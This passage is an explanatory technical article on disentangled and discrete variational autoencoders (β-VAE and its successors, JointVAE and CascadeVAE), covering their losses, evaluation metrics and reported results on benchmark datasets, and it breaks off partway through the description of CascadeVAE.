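# Disentangled and discrete latent variable models (β-VAE, JointVAE, VQ-VAE) as tools for finding readable structure in data, and their limits

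## Variational autoencoders and the idea of a readable code

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and then restore it. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called the code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the code. Training needs no labels because the target output is the input itself. The components of the code are called latent units, "latent" because they do not appear in the data. Disentangled and discrete latent variable models are autoencoders meant to produce a code that a person can read, with an object's size in one component, for example, and its position in another. β-VAE uses continuous numbers for the code, VQ-VAE uses entries from a learned list of vectors (a codebook), and JointVAE uses a mixture of continuous numbers and categories. All three build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced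 in 2013.

Compression alone gives no reason to expect a readable code. The usual loss for a plain autoencoder is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, averaged over the data. As Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, minimising this loss amounts to principal component analysis when both networks are linear and the code is shorter than the input. Principal component analysis describes data by uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, but nonlinear networks don't guarantee even that much structure. Suppose a decoder can restore an image from two numbers, a and b. A different decoder can restore it from a + b and a − b, or from far stranger mixtures, with the same loss. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, where they already took it as well known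 that reconstruction alone does not produce useful codes.

### What the variational autoencoder adds

The VAE assumes that data are generated in two steps. A hidden code z is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior, and the observation x is then drawn from a distribution that depends on z. In the standard version, the prior is a standard normal, so the latent units are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder learns the step from z to x. The encoder does the reverse, inferring which codes could have produced a given x. Computing the exact distribution over these codes is intractable, so the encoder outputs an approximation, called the approximate posterior and written q(z|x).

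Training on one image x runs as follows.

1. The encoder computes a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent unit.
2. The program draws a random number ε from a standard normal for each unit and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into a distribution over images. For black-and-white images this is one probability per pixel.
4. The program computes the loss, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower it.

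The formula in step 2 is the reparametrisation trick. Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss, and this can't be done by differentiating through a bare random draw. Writing the draw as μ + σε puts all the randomness in ε, which does not depend on the networks, so the loss can be differentiated with respect to μ and σ. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough, as long as each training step averaged over about 100 images.

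The loss has two parts:

L(x) = E[−ln p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand part is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the actual image a low probability, averaged over the draws of z. The right-hand part, the KL term, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution lies from the prior. The negative of their sum is a lower bound on ln p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the image, and the gap between this bound and ln p(x) is the encoder's approximation error. Lowering the loss therefore tends to improve both the model of the data and the encoder's approximation, as Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*.

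For a single Gaussian unit the KL term has a closed form:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows as the mean moves away from 0 or the spread departs from 1. For a unit with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, it is ½(2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22), or about 2.25 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) About half of that comes from the displaced mean and half from the narrow spread. The total divergence is the sum over units, because the prior and the encoder both treat the units as independent.

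The KL term roughly penalises the information that the code carries about the input. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares each latent unit to a noisy channel. If a unit has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, its value reveals nothing about the input. To distinguish one image from another, the encoder must spread the means apart or shrink the variances. Both raise the KL term, whose average over the data is an upper limit on the information the code carries. Penalising this term makes the distributions for different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that fits a different image better. These mix-ups raise the reconstruction error least when the images look alike, so the loss favours codes in which neighbouring values represent similar images. A plain autoencoder's loss does not particularly favour such codes.

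Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) argue in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that with too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which closeness means nothing. If there is too much overlap, the code carries almost no information about the image.

An extreme case of the latter is posterior collapse, a training failure in which the decoder ignores some or all latent units. Early in training the decoder is poor, so information in the code does little to reduce the reconstruction error but immediately raises the KL term. The easiest way to lower the loss is then to set μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image. The decoder learns to do without the code, and training can get stuck there. Kingma and Welling describe two remedies from earlier work. The first slowly raises the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 over many passes through the data. The second, "free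 bits", sets a minimum of λ nats for each group of units, below which reducing the information further does not lower the loss. Values of λ from 0.125 to 2 all worked well. Collapse of a few units can be harmless when the code has more units than the data need.

### Factors of variation and disentangled codes

Checking whether a code is readable requires data whose make-up is known. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built *dSprites* for this purpose and called it a "unit test". The dataset consists of 64 × 64 images, each with one white shape on a black background. A program generated them from five settings: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The documentation lists colour as a sixth setting, but it is always white.

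These five properties are factors of variation, meaning properties that differ between examples in a data set. Their values determine all 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image, and an ideal code would recover those five values. In the working definition used by Burgess and colleagues, a code is disentangled when single latent units are sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. For example, one unit should change when the heart moves to the right, and a different one when it grows. If both changes affect the same units, the code is entangled.

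The usual way to inspect a unit is a latent traversal. One encodes an image, moves a single unit through a range of values (often −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of a standard normal) while holding the others fixed, and decodes at each step to produce a row of pictures. In a disentangled dSprites code, one row would show a heart moving from left to right with its size and angle unchanged.

An ordinary VAE does not reliably give such rows. Burgess and colleagues trained one on images even simpler than dSprites, each showing a blurred white blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The VAE spread these two factors over four latent units. The blob moved smoothly along much of each traversal, but at certain points a small step in the code made it jump, and some decoded images near those points contained two blobs. When they gave the KL term a much larger weight β, the change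 that defines β-VAE, the model used two units and the jumps disappeared.

Three other data sets with known factors recur in this literature, and *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes them all:

- Shapes3D has 480,000 computer-generated images of an object in a room, with six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation.
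- Cars3D has 17,568 colour renderings of car models, which show the cars from 24 rotation angles, and three factors.
- SmallNORB has 48,600 images of 50 toys from five categories (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars), under varying lighting, camera elevation and viewing angle, with five factors in all.

The definition with one unit per factor is a convention, and it fits some factors badly. Shape in dSprites has three values with no natural order, so a continuous number represents it poorly. Rotation in three dimensions fits even worse, because turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The turns about separate axes therefore cannot be independent factors. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* and propose defining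 factors through transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the others alone. Their definition lets a factor occupy several units and accepts rotated axes within that group of units. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) still found no formal definition in wide use in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, and most experiments keep to one unit per factor.

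### Why a disentangled code was supposed to be readable

The goal of separating the factors that produce data is older than the VAE. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact so heavily in an image that a learning system ought to separate them before doing anything else. They preferred separation, which rearranges information without discarding it, to the more common strategy of making features insensitive to whatever a task does not need, because one seldom knows in advance what later tasks will need. They left open how to turn this goal into a training loss, and the VAE, with its prior of independent units, looked like part of an answer.

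Interpretability soon became a standard reason to want such codes. Someone trying to understand an entangled code has to study its units in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With a disentangled code for dSprites, they only have to look at five traversals and label each with the property that changes, such as "size" or "horizontal position". Disentangled codes appealed even more to scientists with large amounts of unlabelled data, because a unit might track a property that nobody had thought to measure.

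This reasoning runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Independence:** the latent units are statistically independent of one another.
- **Match:** each unit corresponds to one true factor of variation.
- **Understanding:** a person can tell what each unit stands for.

Independence is the easiest property to check because it concerns only the code. But the result depends on whether one tests the sampled values z, which training uses and controls, or the means μ, which researchers usually read. Locatello and colleagues tested β-VAE and five related methods and found that the units were uncorrelated in the sampled codes but correlated in the means.

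Independent units also need not match the true factors. Two independent standard normal units stay independent and standard normal after a 45° rotation of their axes, so units for "up and to the right" and "down and to the right" can be as independent as units for horizontal and vertical position. The true factors may themselves be dependent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of hair length and gender, which are distinct concepts but are correlated in photographs of faces. A method that requires independent units has to distort at least one of them.

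A match also presupposes that true factors exist. They do in dSprites, because a program generated the images from them. For many real data sets, Mathieu and colleagues doubt that a well-defined list of factors exists, and where one does, it may be far longer than the code. Even when there are only two factors, the choice of factors can be ambiguous. Simon and colleagues consider the position of a ball on a field, which can be fully described by x and y or by a distance and an angle. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, assuming independence favours x and y, but data need not be distributed this way. They propose defining factors by their effects, so that each factor changes the observation in a direction at right angles to the others. Distance and angle also satisfy that condition, so Simon and colleagues add that every combination of values must be possible. On a rectangular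 field, this again selects x and y, because the ball can reach the greatest distance from the centre only at the angles of the corners.

No calculation on a code can establish that people understand it. A unit might follow the phase of a wave exactly and still mean nothing to someone who doesn't know what phase is. A unit that moves a heart along a diagonal is easy to describe, even though it matches neither of the position factors in dSprites. Researchers score disentanglement by comparing units with known factors, which they assume are interpretable. When Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, eight years after the first VAE, they knew of no work that had compared those scores with what people understood.

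## How β-VAE separates continuous factors

β-VAE differs from the ordinary VAE by a single number. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the KL term by a constant β:

L(x) = E[−ln p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Setting β = 1 gives the VAE. At higher values, each nat of KL divergence raises the loss unless it reduces reconstruction error by at least β nats. The unit from the earlier example, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, had a KL divergence of about 2.25 nats, which adds about 9 nats to the loss at β = 4. If the unit reduces reconstruction error by less than that on average, training pushes it back towards the prior and it falls out of use.

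Training can also make a unit less precise without switching it off. Widening σ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the KL divergence in the example to 1.44 nats. This lowers the KL term of the loss by 0.8 nats at β = 1 and by 3.2 nats at β = 4. At β = 4, training therefore favours the wider σ unless it adds more than 3.2 nats of reconstruction error.

Higgins and colleagues derived β from the problem of finding the best reconstruction while keeping the KL divergence below a ceiling. β is the multiplier on that constraint, so a larger β corresponds to a lower ceiling. The best value depends on the data set and the networks and can't be calculated directly, so Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing it either by scoring the units against known factors or by looking at traversals. Their published traversals used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for CelebA, a collection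 of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities.

A β value reported in one paper means little in another, because β only sets the weight of the KL term relative to the reconstruction error. To get the same balance between the two terms, a program that averages the error over the 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image needs a β 4,096 times smaller than a program that sums it.

In the CelebA traversals, one unit of the β-VAE turned the head, another changed the expression and another the hairstyle. In the VAE, turning the head also changed the expression, the gender and whether the person wore glasses. Higgins and colleagues briefly explained the difference by arguing that the prior has independent units, so weighting the KL term more heavily should favour independence, and that limited capacity should favour an efficient code. Later work decomposed the KL term to find out which of these matters.

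### Why β-VAE loses detail

Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set. One samples from it by picking an image at random, encoding it and drawing a code. Inserting q(z) into the logarithm inside the KL term gives

ln [q(z|x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p(z)]

Now average both sides over all images and over the codes drawn for each. The left side becomes the average KL term. The average of ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] is the mutual information I(x; z), the amount of information that the code carries about the image. The average of ln [q(z) / p(z)] is the divergence between the overall code distribution and the prior. So

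average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Kim and Mnih (2018) use this identity in *Disentangling by Factorising* to explain the main weakness of β-VAE. A larger β pulls q(z) harder towards a prior with independent units, which makes the units more independent, as intended. But it also penalises I(x; z) more heavily, and the decoder needs that information to reconstruct the image.

A single unit shows the problem. Suppose the encoder always outputs σ = 0.2, and the means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.96 across the data set. The sampled codes then have variance 0.96 + 0.04 = 1, so q(z) equals the prior and KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) is zero. The average KL term is still 1.61 nats, all of which is information about the image. Raising β from 1 to 4 increases the penalty on this unit from 1.61 to 6.44 nats, although its overall distribution needs no correction.

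Fine detail degrades most, because it affects few pixels and encoding it reduces reconstruction error only a little per nat. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) measured this loss on dSprites in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. The error per pixel rose from 0.0017 for the VAE to 0.0032 at β = 4 and 0.0113 at β = 60, where the decoded shapes looked like hazy blobs. But the units matched the factors far better at β = 60. The SAP score, which measures how much better the best unit predicts each factor than the second-best unit does, rose from 0.04 to 0.55.

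Some of the lost detail concerns attributes that people can name. Kumar and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to predict facial attributes in CelebA from the encoder's means. As β rose from 1 to 8, its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.7% for wavy hair and from 83.9% to 80.5% for gender, but stayed at about 90% for bangs. If β is very large, the code holds too little information to recover the factors at all. Kim and Mnih therefore expect disentanglement to peak at some intermediate β above 1, with a higher reconstruction error than the VAE's.

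### The order in which factors enter the code

Burgess and colleagues attribute the separation to the limit on how much information the code can carry. When the limit is tight, the loss is lowest if the code carries only the information that reduces reconstruction error most per nat. For dSprites this is position, because decoding a shape a few pixels from its true place gets many pixels badly wrong. Each additional nat about position reduces the error less, until a nat about size would reduce it more. They hypothesize that size then tends to occupy its own unit, because the encoder sets precision separately for each unit and the two factors need different amounts.

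They tested the order with a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors instead of an image. The model multiplied each factor by a learned scale and added a learned amount of noise, and a decoder drew the image from these noisy values. During training they raised the permitted KL divergence steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model gave capacity only to horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. It began to encode size at around 6 nats. The decoded images showed only the position correctly at 3.1 nats, position and size at 7.3, shape as well at 15.4, and rotation as well at 23.8.

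The experiment supports the ordering but not the claim that factors get separate units, because the model received the factors already separated. The KL term also overstates the information in the code. Identifying one of 737,280 equally likely images takes only ln 737,280, or about 13.5 nats, so when the KL term is 23.8 nats, at least 10 of them must come from mismatch between q(z) and the prior.

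Burgess and colleagues turned this account into a training schedule. They replaced the weighted KL term with a penalty for missing a target C:

L(x) = E[−ln p(x|z)] + γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

With γ = 1,000, the KL divergence stays close to C. For dSprites, C rose linearly from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for CelebA it rose to 50 nats. A fixed β penalises information equally throughout training, whereas this schedule restricts information while the first factors enter the code and later allows enough for a sharp image.

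On a coloured version of dSprites, a ten-unit model trained this way had one unit each for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three for colour. The other two units were unused. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The evidence is traversals on this data set and on images of chairs, so it does not establish how often a new training run would turn out as well.

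### Penalising only dependence between units

Kim and Mnih took a different view: penalising information more than a VAE does might be unnecessary. What they wanted from the KL term was the pressure towards independence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) isolated this pressure in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* by splitting the divergence from the prior once more:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

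The sum on the right measures how far each unit's distribution, taken alone, is from its prior. The other part, the total correlation, measures how far the units' joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent and their individual distributions stayed the same. It is zero only when the units are independent. For two normally distributed units with a correlation of 0.8, it is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats. Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE works because it penalises total correlation, and that the extra penalty on information is a harmful side effect.

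Total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every image in the data set. Evaluating q(z) exactly at a single point requires a pass through all the images. The successors of β-VAE differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

#### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, adds γ times an estimate of the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. The estimate comes from a discriminator, an extra network trained to tell real codes from shuffled ones.

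1. The encoder produces codes for a batch of 64 images.
2. The program shuffles the values of each unit separately across a second batch of codes. A shuffled code might combine the first unit's value from one image with the second unit's value from another. This destroys any dependence between units but leaves each unit's own distribution unchanged.
3. The discriminator estimates the probability D(z) that a code is real and not shuffled.
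4. The average of ln [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over the real codes serves as the estimate of total correlation, and the encoder changes so as to lower it.
5. The discriminator trains on both sets of codes to keep up with the encoder.

If the units are independent, shuffling does not change their joint distribution, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ.

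On dSprites, FactorVAE gave better separation than β-VAE for the same reconstruction quality. The best average score over ten runs was about 0.82 for FactorVAE (γ = 40) and 0.73 for β-VAE (β = 4), both with a reconstruction error of around 45. The score is the accuracy of using the unit that varied least across a group of images to predict which factor was constant in that group. Random guessing among the five factors would give 0.2. On Shapes3D, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570).

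Neither β-VAE nor FactorVAE reliably captured shape in dSprites, and across many runs on Shapes3D both struggled to separate shape from size. Models with equal reconstruction error can also differ in how well they model the data. For the best-scoring models on dSprites, Kim and Mnih estimated ln p(x) at −46.1 for β-VAE and −51.9 for FactorVAE, against −43.3 for a VAE. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE had the higher estimate, at −3,520 against −3,534 for β-VAE.

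Kim and Mnih note that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. If every unit collapses to the prior, the total correlation is zero, but the code carries no information about the input. Locatello and colleagues later proved that even in an informative code, independent units can still mix factors.

#### β-TCVAE

Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE also penalises total correlation, but without a discriminator. It multiplies this part of the KL term by β and leaves the other two parts with a weight of 1. Mathematically, its objective is the same as FactorVAE's when β = 1 + γ.

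The difficulty is estimating q(z) from one batch. A code drawn for a certain image is likely under that image's own distribution and very unlikely under almost all others. A random batch will usually leave out the one image that matters and so put q(z) far too low. Chen and colleagues therefore always include the code's own image and reduce its weight to allow for the fact that it did not get there by chance. For a batch of M images from a data set of N, the estimate is

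q(z) ≈ (1 / NM) · Σ q(z|xⱼ)

with the sum running over the batch. The resulting estimate of the average of ln q(z) is biased downwards, but it adds no network and no settings to tune. Kim and Mnih had tried a plain batch average. Even with 10,000 images it gave negative values for the total correlation, which are impossible.

As β increased, β-TCVAE continued to model the data better than β-VAE. It also scored higher on the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures the difference between the most informative unit and the second most informative unit for each factor. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE learned two properties that β-VAE did not: the chair's material and the leg rotation of swivel chairs. β-VAE's unit for leg style did not affect every chair in the same way.

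Chen and colleagues also compared average total correlation with average MIG across values of β, with 40 runs per value. The two were negatively related, strongly in β-TCVAE and more weakly in β-VAE, which favours their explanation over one based on restricted information. But removing the penalty on I(x; z) made no significant difference, so the ordinary VAE's weight on information seems to do little harm.

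Their results also show that a single run is unreliable. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored fairly high, but the rest could score poorly. Network design also mattered. With fully connected layers, FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, the reverse of what Kim and Mnih found with convolutional networks.

#### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues had already proposed a simpler penalty in 2017. Their DIP-VAE compares only the covariances of the code with those of the prior. The prior's covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the method penalizes squared differences from those values. It can compute the code's covariance matrix directly from a batch, without a discriminator or an estimate of q(z).

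Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. If a is drawn from a standard normal, and one unit has the value a and another has the value a² − 1, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

DIP-VAE has two variants. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the means μ, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled codes z. The choice matters when the code has more units than the data have factors. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every unit's mean towards 1, which keeps all units active and can split one factor among several of them. In DIP-VAE-II, an unneeded unit can reach a variance of 1 through noise alone.

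The results fit this reasoning. On dSprites, which has few factors, DIP-VAE-I reached an SAP score of only 0.19. DIP-VAE-II reached 0.53, slightly below β-VAE's 0.55 at β = 60, but its error of 0.0079 per pixel was about 30% lower than β-VAE's. On CelebA, which has many more factors, DIP-VAE-I came within 1% of the SAP score of β-VAE at β = 32. Its error was 0.090, close to the VAE's 0.088, while β-VAE's was 0.157.

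### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still tries to remove the need to choose β. Two earlier methods, ControlVAE and DynamicVAE, adjust β continually during training to steer the KL divergence towards a target, but someone then has to choose the target. Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) instead treat the weights as quantities to learn in *L-VAE*. Their loss is equivalent to

L = (1/a) · reconstruction error + (1/b) · KL + a + b

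where gradient descent adjusts a and b along with the networks. The added a + b stops training from shrinking the loss by making both weights tiny. The ratio a/b plays the role of β.

The learned ratio was 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D (objects on a robotic arm), 2.34 on Falcor3D (a living room under changing light) and 0.95 on Isaac3D (a robotic arm in a kitchen). L-VAE reconstructed images better than a tuned β-VAE on all four datasets, but its disentanglement scores were not always higher. On Kim and Mnih's score, L-VAE beat β-VAE on dSprites (0.77 to 0.74) and Isaac3D (0.61 to 0.52) but lost on Falcor3D (0.47 to 0.61). On MIG, the two tied on dSprites, and β-VAE scored higher on Isaac3D.

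L-VAE probably does not learn the β that separates factors best. For fixed networks, the loss is lowest when a is the square root of the reconstruction error and b is the square root of the KL term. The learned β therefore reflects the relative size of the two losses, and the formula does not measure disentanglement. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues also used a disentanglement score, which requires known factors, to choose the batch size, learning rate and length of training. They found that a β below 1 can improve separation on MPI3D and Isaac3D, which is a good reason not to search only above 1. But they measured reconstruction by squared error, whose scale is partly arbitrary, so 1 is not a natural dividing line there.

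Other researchers have moved away from independence as the training goal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked total correlation and MIG while training β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE on dSprites. Total correlation fell in all three, but MIG fluctuated and sometimes declined. Falling total correlation is therefore a poor sign of progress within a run. This does not contradict the relationship that Chen and colleagues reported, which holds between averages over many finished runs.

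*Disentanglement in Difference* proposes an alternative, DiD, which starts from an image generator. DiD changes one unit of a random code, then a different unit, and generates the images before and after each change. Another network encodes each change, and training pushes the encodings for different units apart. On dSprites, DiD reached an MIG of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for β-VAE, 0.32 for β-TCVAE and 0.38 for FactorVAE.

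*Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Essalih, Khoufache et al., 2026) lets several latent units represent one factor. Its model, LBM-VAE, replaces the standard normal prior with one that sorts images into clusters and latent units into groups, both learned during training. On Shapes3D, one group of units affected only the object's orientation and another only the wall colour, but a third still mixed object colour, shape and floor colour. LBM-VAE should do better on DCI-D, which measures whether each unit helps to predict only one factor, than on MIG, which drops when several units encode the same factor.

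Both papers use β-VAE and β-TCVAE as baselines on Shapes3D. Two of the entries from Essalih and colleagues add HFS, a penalty that encourages every combination of unit values to be possible without requiring the units to be independent.

| Method | MIG, Zhang and colleagues | MIG, Essalih and colleagues | DCI-D, Zhang and colleagues | DCI-D, Essalih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
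| β-TCVAE | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| FactorVAE | 0.39 | – | 0.38 | – |
| DynamicVAE | 0.58 | – | 0.42 | – |
| DiD | 0.63 | – | 0.49 | – |
| β-VAE + HFS | – | 0.62 | – | 0.77 |
| β-TCVAE + HFS | – | 0.53 | – | 0.85 |
| LBM-VAE | – | 0.45 | – | 0.90 |

Within each paper, β-VAE scores below the newest method on both metrics. Comparisons between the papers are much less reliable, because Zhang and colleagues used β = 4 for β-VAE, Essalih and colleagues used β = 6, and their training set-ups also differed. β-VAE's MIG is 0.20 lower in the later paper, a larger gap than the 0.16 between β-VAE and DiD in the earlier one. Its DCI-D is higher in the later paper, at 0.60, which exceeds every DCI-D score in the earlier one.

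## How JointVAE combines continuous and categorical factors

β-VAE and its successors represent every factor by continuous numbers. This suits position and size, but not the identity of a handwritten digit, because there is no digit halfway between a 3 and a 4. Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, tried β-VAE with a wide range of settings on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. None of them disentangled the code. Moving a unit that altered slant or thickness also turned one digit into another, and gradually raising the capacity during training did not help.

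The VAE loss favours codes whose neighbouring values decode to similar images. A slanted 4 can look more like a slanted 9 than like an upright 4, so a smooth path through the code easily crosses from one digit to another. Dupont's JointVAE adds categorical units to a VAE's continuous ones. For MNIST it has ten continuous units and one categorical unit with ten possible values. The categorical unit is meant to hold the digit, and the continuous units its style.

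### Drawing a category that gradient descent can use

For a categorical unit with n values, the encoder outputs n probabilities, α₁ to αₙ, and the model samples a category from them during training. The reparametrisation trick for normal distributions does not work here, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the sampled category unchanged, so gradient descent has no information about which way to adjust them.

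JointVAE uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. For each category, the program draws a random number gₖ from a fixed distribution, the standard Gumbel, and adds it to ln αₖ. The category with the highest total is an exact draw from the probabilities. Picking the highest total is still an all-or-nothing step, so the program converts the totals into weights that add up to 1:

yₖ = exp((ln αₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σᵢ exp((ln αᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

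The decoder receives these weights, which change smoothly with the probabilities. The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to selecting a single category. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.3, 1.0 and −0.5. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04, a blend of categories. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.996, 0.004 and almost 0.

A high temperature trains the decoder on mixtures of categories, while a low one makes the gradients erratic. *Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search* (2025) calls this sensitivity to temperature a major hurdle in practice. A common variant gives the decoder only the category with the highest weight but computes the gradient as if the decoder had received all the weights.

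### Why the categorical unit needs its own capacity target

JointVAE's prior makes all n categories equally likely. The KL term of a categorical unit is then

KL = Σ αₖ ln(n αₖ) = ln n − H(α)

where H(α) is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the encoder is about the category. The KL term is 0 when the encoder gives every category the same probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when the encoder is certain. A ten-way unit can therefore carry at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A continuous unit has no such ceiling, because its KL term keeps growing as σ shrinks.

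Dupont assumed that the continuous code z and the category c are independent, both in the prior and in the encoder's output for a given image. The KL term then splits into a continuous part, KL_z, and a categorical part, KL_c. When Dupont put both parts into the β-VAE loss, the model did not use the categorical unit. A single rising capacity target had the same result. It fixes only the sum of the two parts, and the continuous units can account for the whole sum, even encoding the digit's identity in tangled form. Dupont also tried a larger β for the continuous part and a smaller one for the categorical part, but depending on the values, the model either still did not use the category or used it for continuous factors.

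Separate targets worked better:

L = E[−ln p(x|z, c)] + γ · |KL_z − C_z| + γ · |KL_c − C_c|

For MNIST, Dupont set γ to 30 and raised both targets towards 5 nats over 25,000 training steps, but capped the categorical target at ln 10 nats, which it reached after about 11,500 steps. From then on, any uncertainty about an image's category added to the loss.

However, an encoder can be certain of a category that reveals nothing about the image. One that confidently put every image in category 3 would also have a categorical KL term of 2.3 nats, all of it from the mismatch between the categories in use and the uniform prior. Only the reconstruction error discourages this solution.

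### Results on digits and shapes

On MNIST, the categorical unit identified 88.7% of test digits. Training used no labels, but someone has to inspect the categories afterwards to see which digit each one represents. Three continuous units controlled slant, stroke thickness and width. The model learned to encode digit identity first, probably because this reduced the reconstruction error most. Even in the published examples, the model sometimes confused 5 and 8.

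JointVAE did less well on dSprites. With six continuous units and one three-way unit for shape, it averaged 0.69 on Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score, against 0.73 for β-VAE and 0.82 for FactorVAE. Dupont had left out runs in which the model collapsed. The dataset's squares, ellipses and hearts differ in few pixels, so knowing the shape does little to reduce the reconstruction error. Dupont still judged from traversals that JointVAE separated the shapes better than the other two models. But Jeong and Song (2019), in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, later found that the three-way unit identified the shape in only 44.8% of images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

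Dupont warned that the model was fairly sensitive to its settings, and that even with good settings the result could vary with the random seed. Some disentanglement was easy to get, but cleanly separating digit from style was hard. In Jeong and Song's repeat runs on MNIST, JointVAE with ten continuous units averaged 68.6% accuracy over ten seeds and reached 82.3% in its best run, so the published 88.7% is a poor guide to what a new user should expect. With only four continuous units the average rose to 78.3%, perhaps because the continuous units then had less room to encode digit identity.

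### The user supplies the number of categories

Dupont gave the MNIST model a ten-way unit because there are ten digits. With fewer than ten categories, the model tended to merge digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8. With more than ten, it split digits by writing style. For example, it might separate 2s with a curl at the bottom from 2s without one, or 7s with a middle stroke from 7s without one.

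Many data sets have no known number of categories to give the model. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of thousands of people, a categorical variable with ten values learned ten facial identities. A larger variable learned more identities, and with over 100 categories the model began to use some of them for the angle of the face. Dupont acknowledged that the number of categories was somewhat arbitrary and that facial identity might not be a discrete factor. On FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, the model found dresses, trousers, bags and several others, but it did not separate all the classes. Some of them, such as shirts and T-shirts, are very similar.

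Getting ten neat groups from a JointVAE trained with ten categories therefore doesn't show that the data contain ten kinds of thing. Other clustering models share the problem. According to *The VampPrior Mixture Model* (2024), VAEs that use a mixture of normal distributions as the prior need the number of clusters to be close to the true number of classes. The paper proposes a Bayesian mixture as the prior instead.

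### Alternating between category and style

Jeong and Song thought that JointVAE asked too much of the encoder by making it infer category and style together. In their model, CascadeVAE, the encoder outputs only the continuous code, and the program finds the categories by trying them out:

1. The encoder produces a continuous code for each image in a batch of 64.
2. The program decodes each code once with every possible category and records how well each result fits the image.
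3. It chooses categories for the whole batch to give the best total fit, minus a penalty for every pair of images in the same category. An exact algorithm solves this without a Gumbel-softmax approximation.
4. Gradient descent updates both networks with the chosen categories held fixed.

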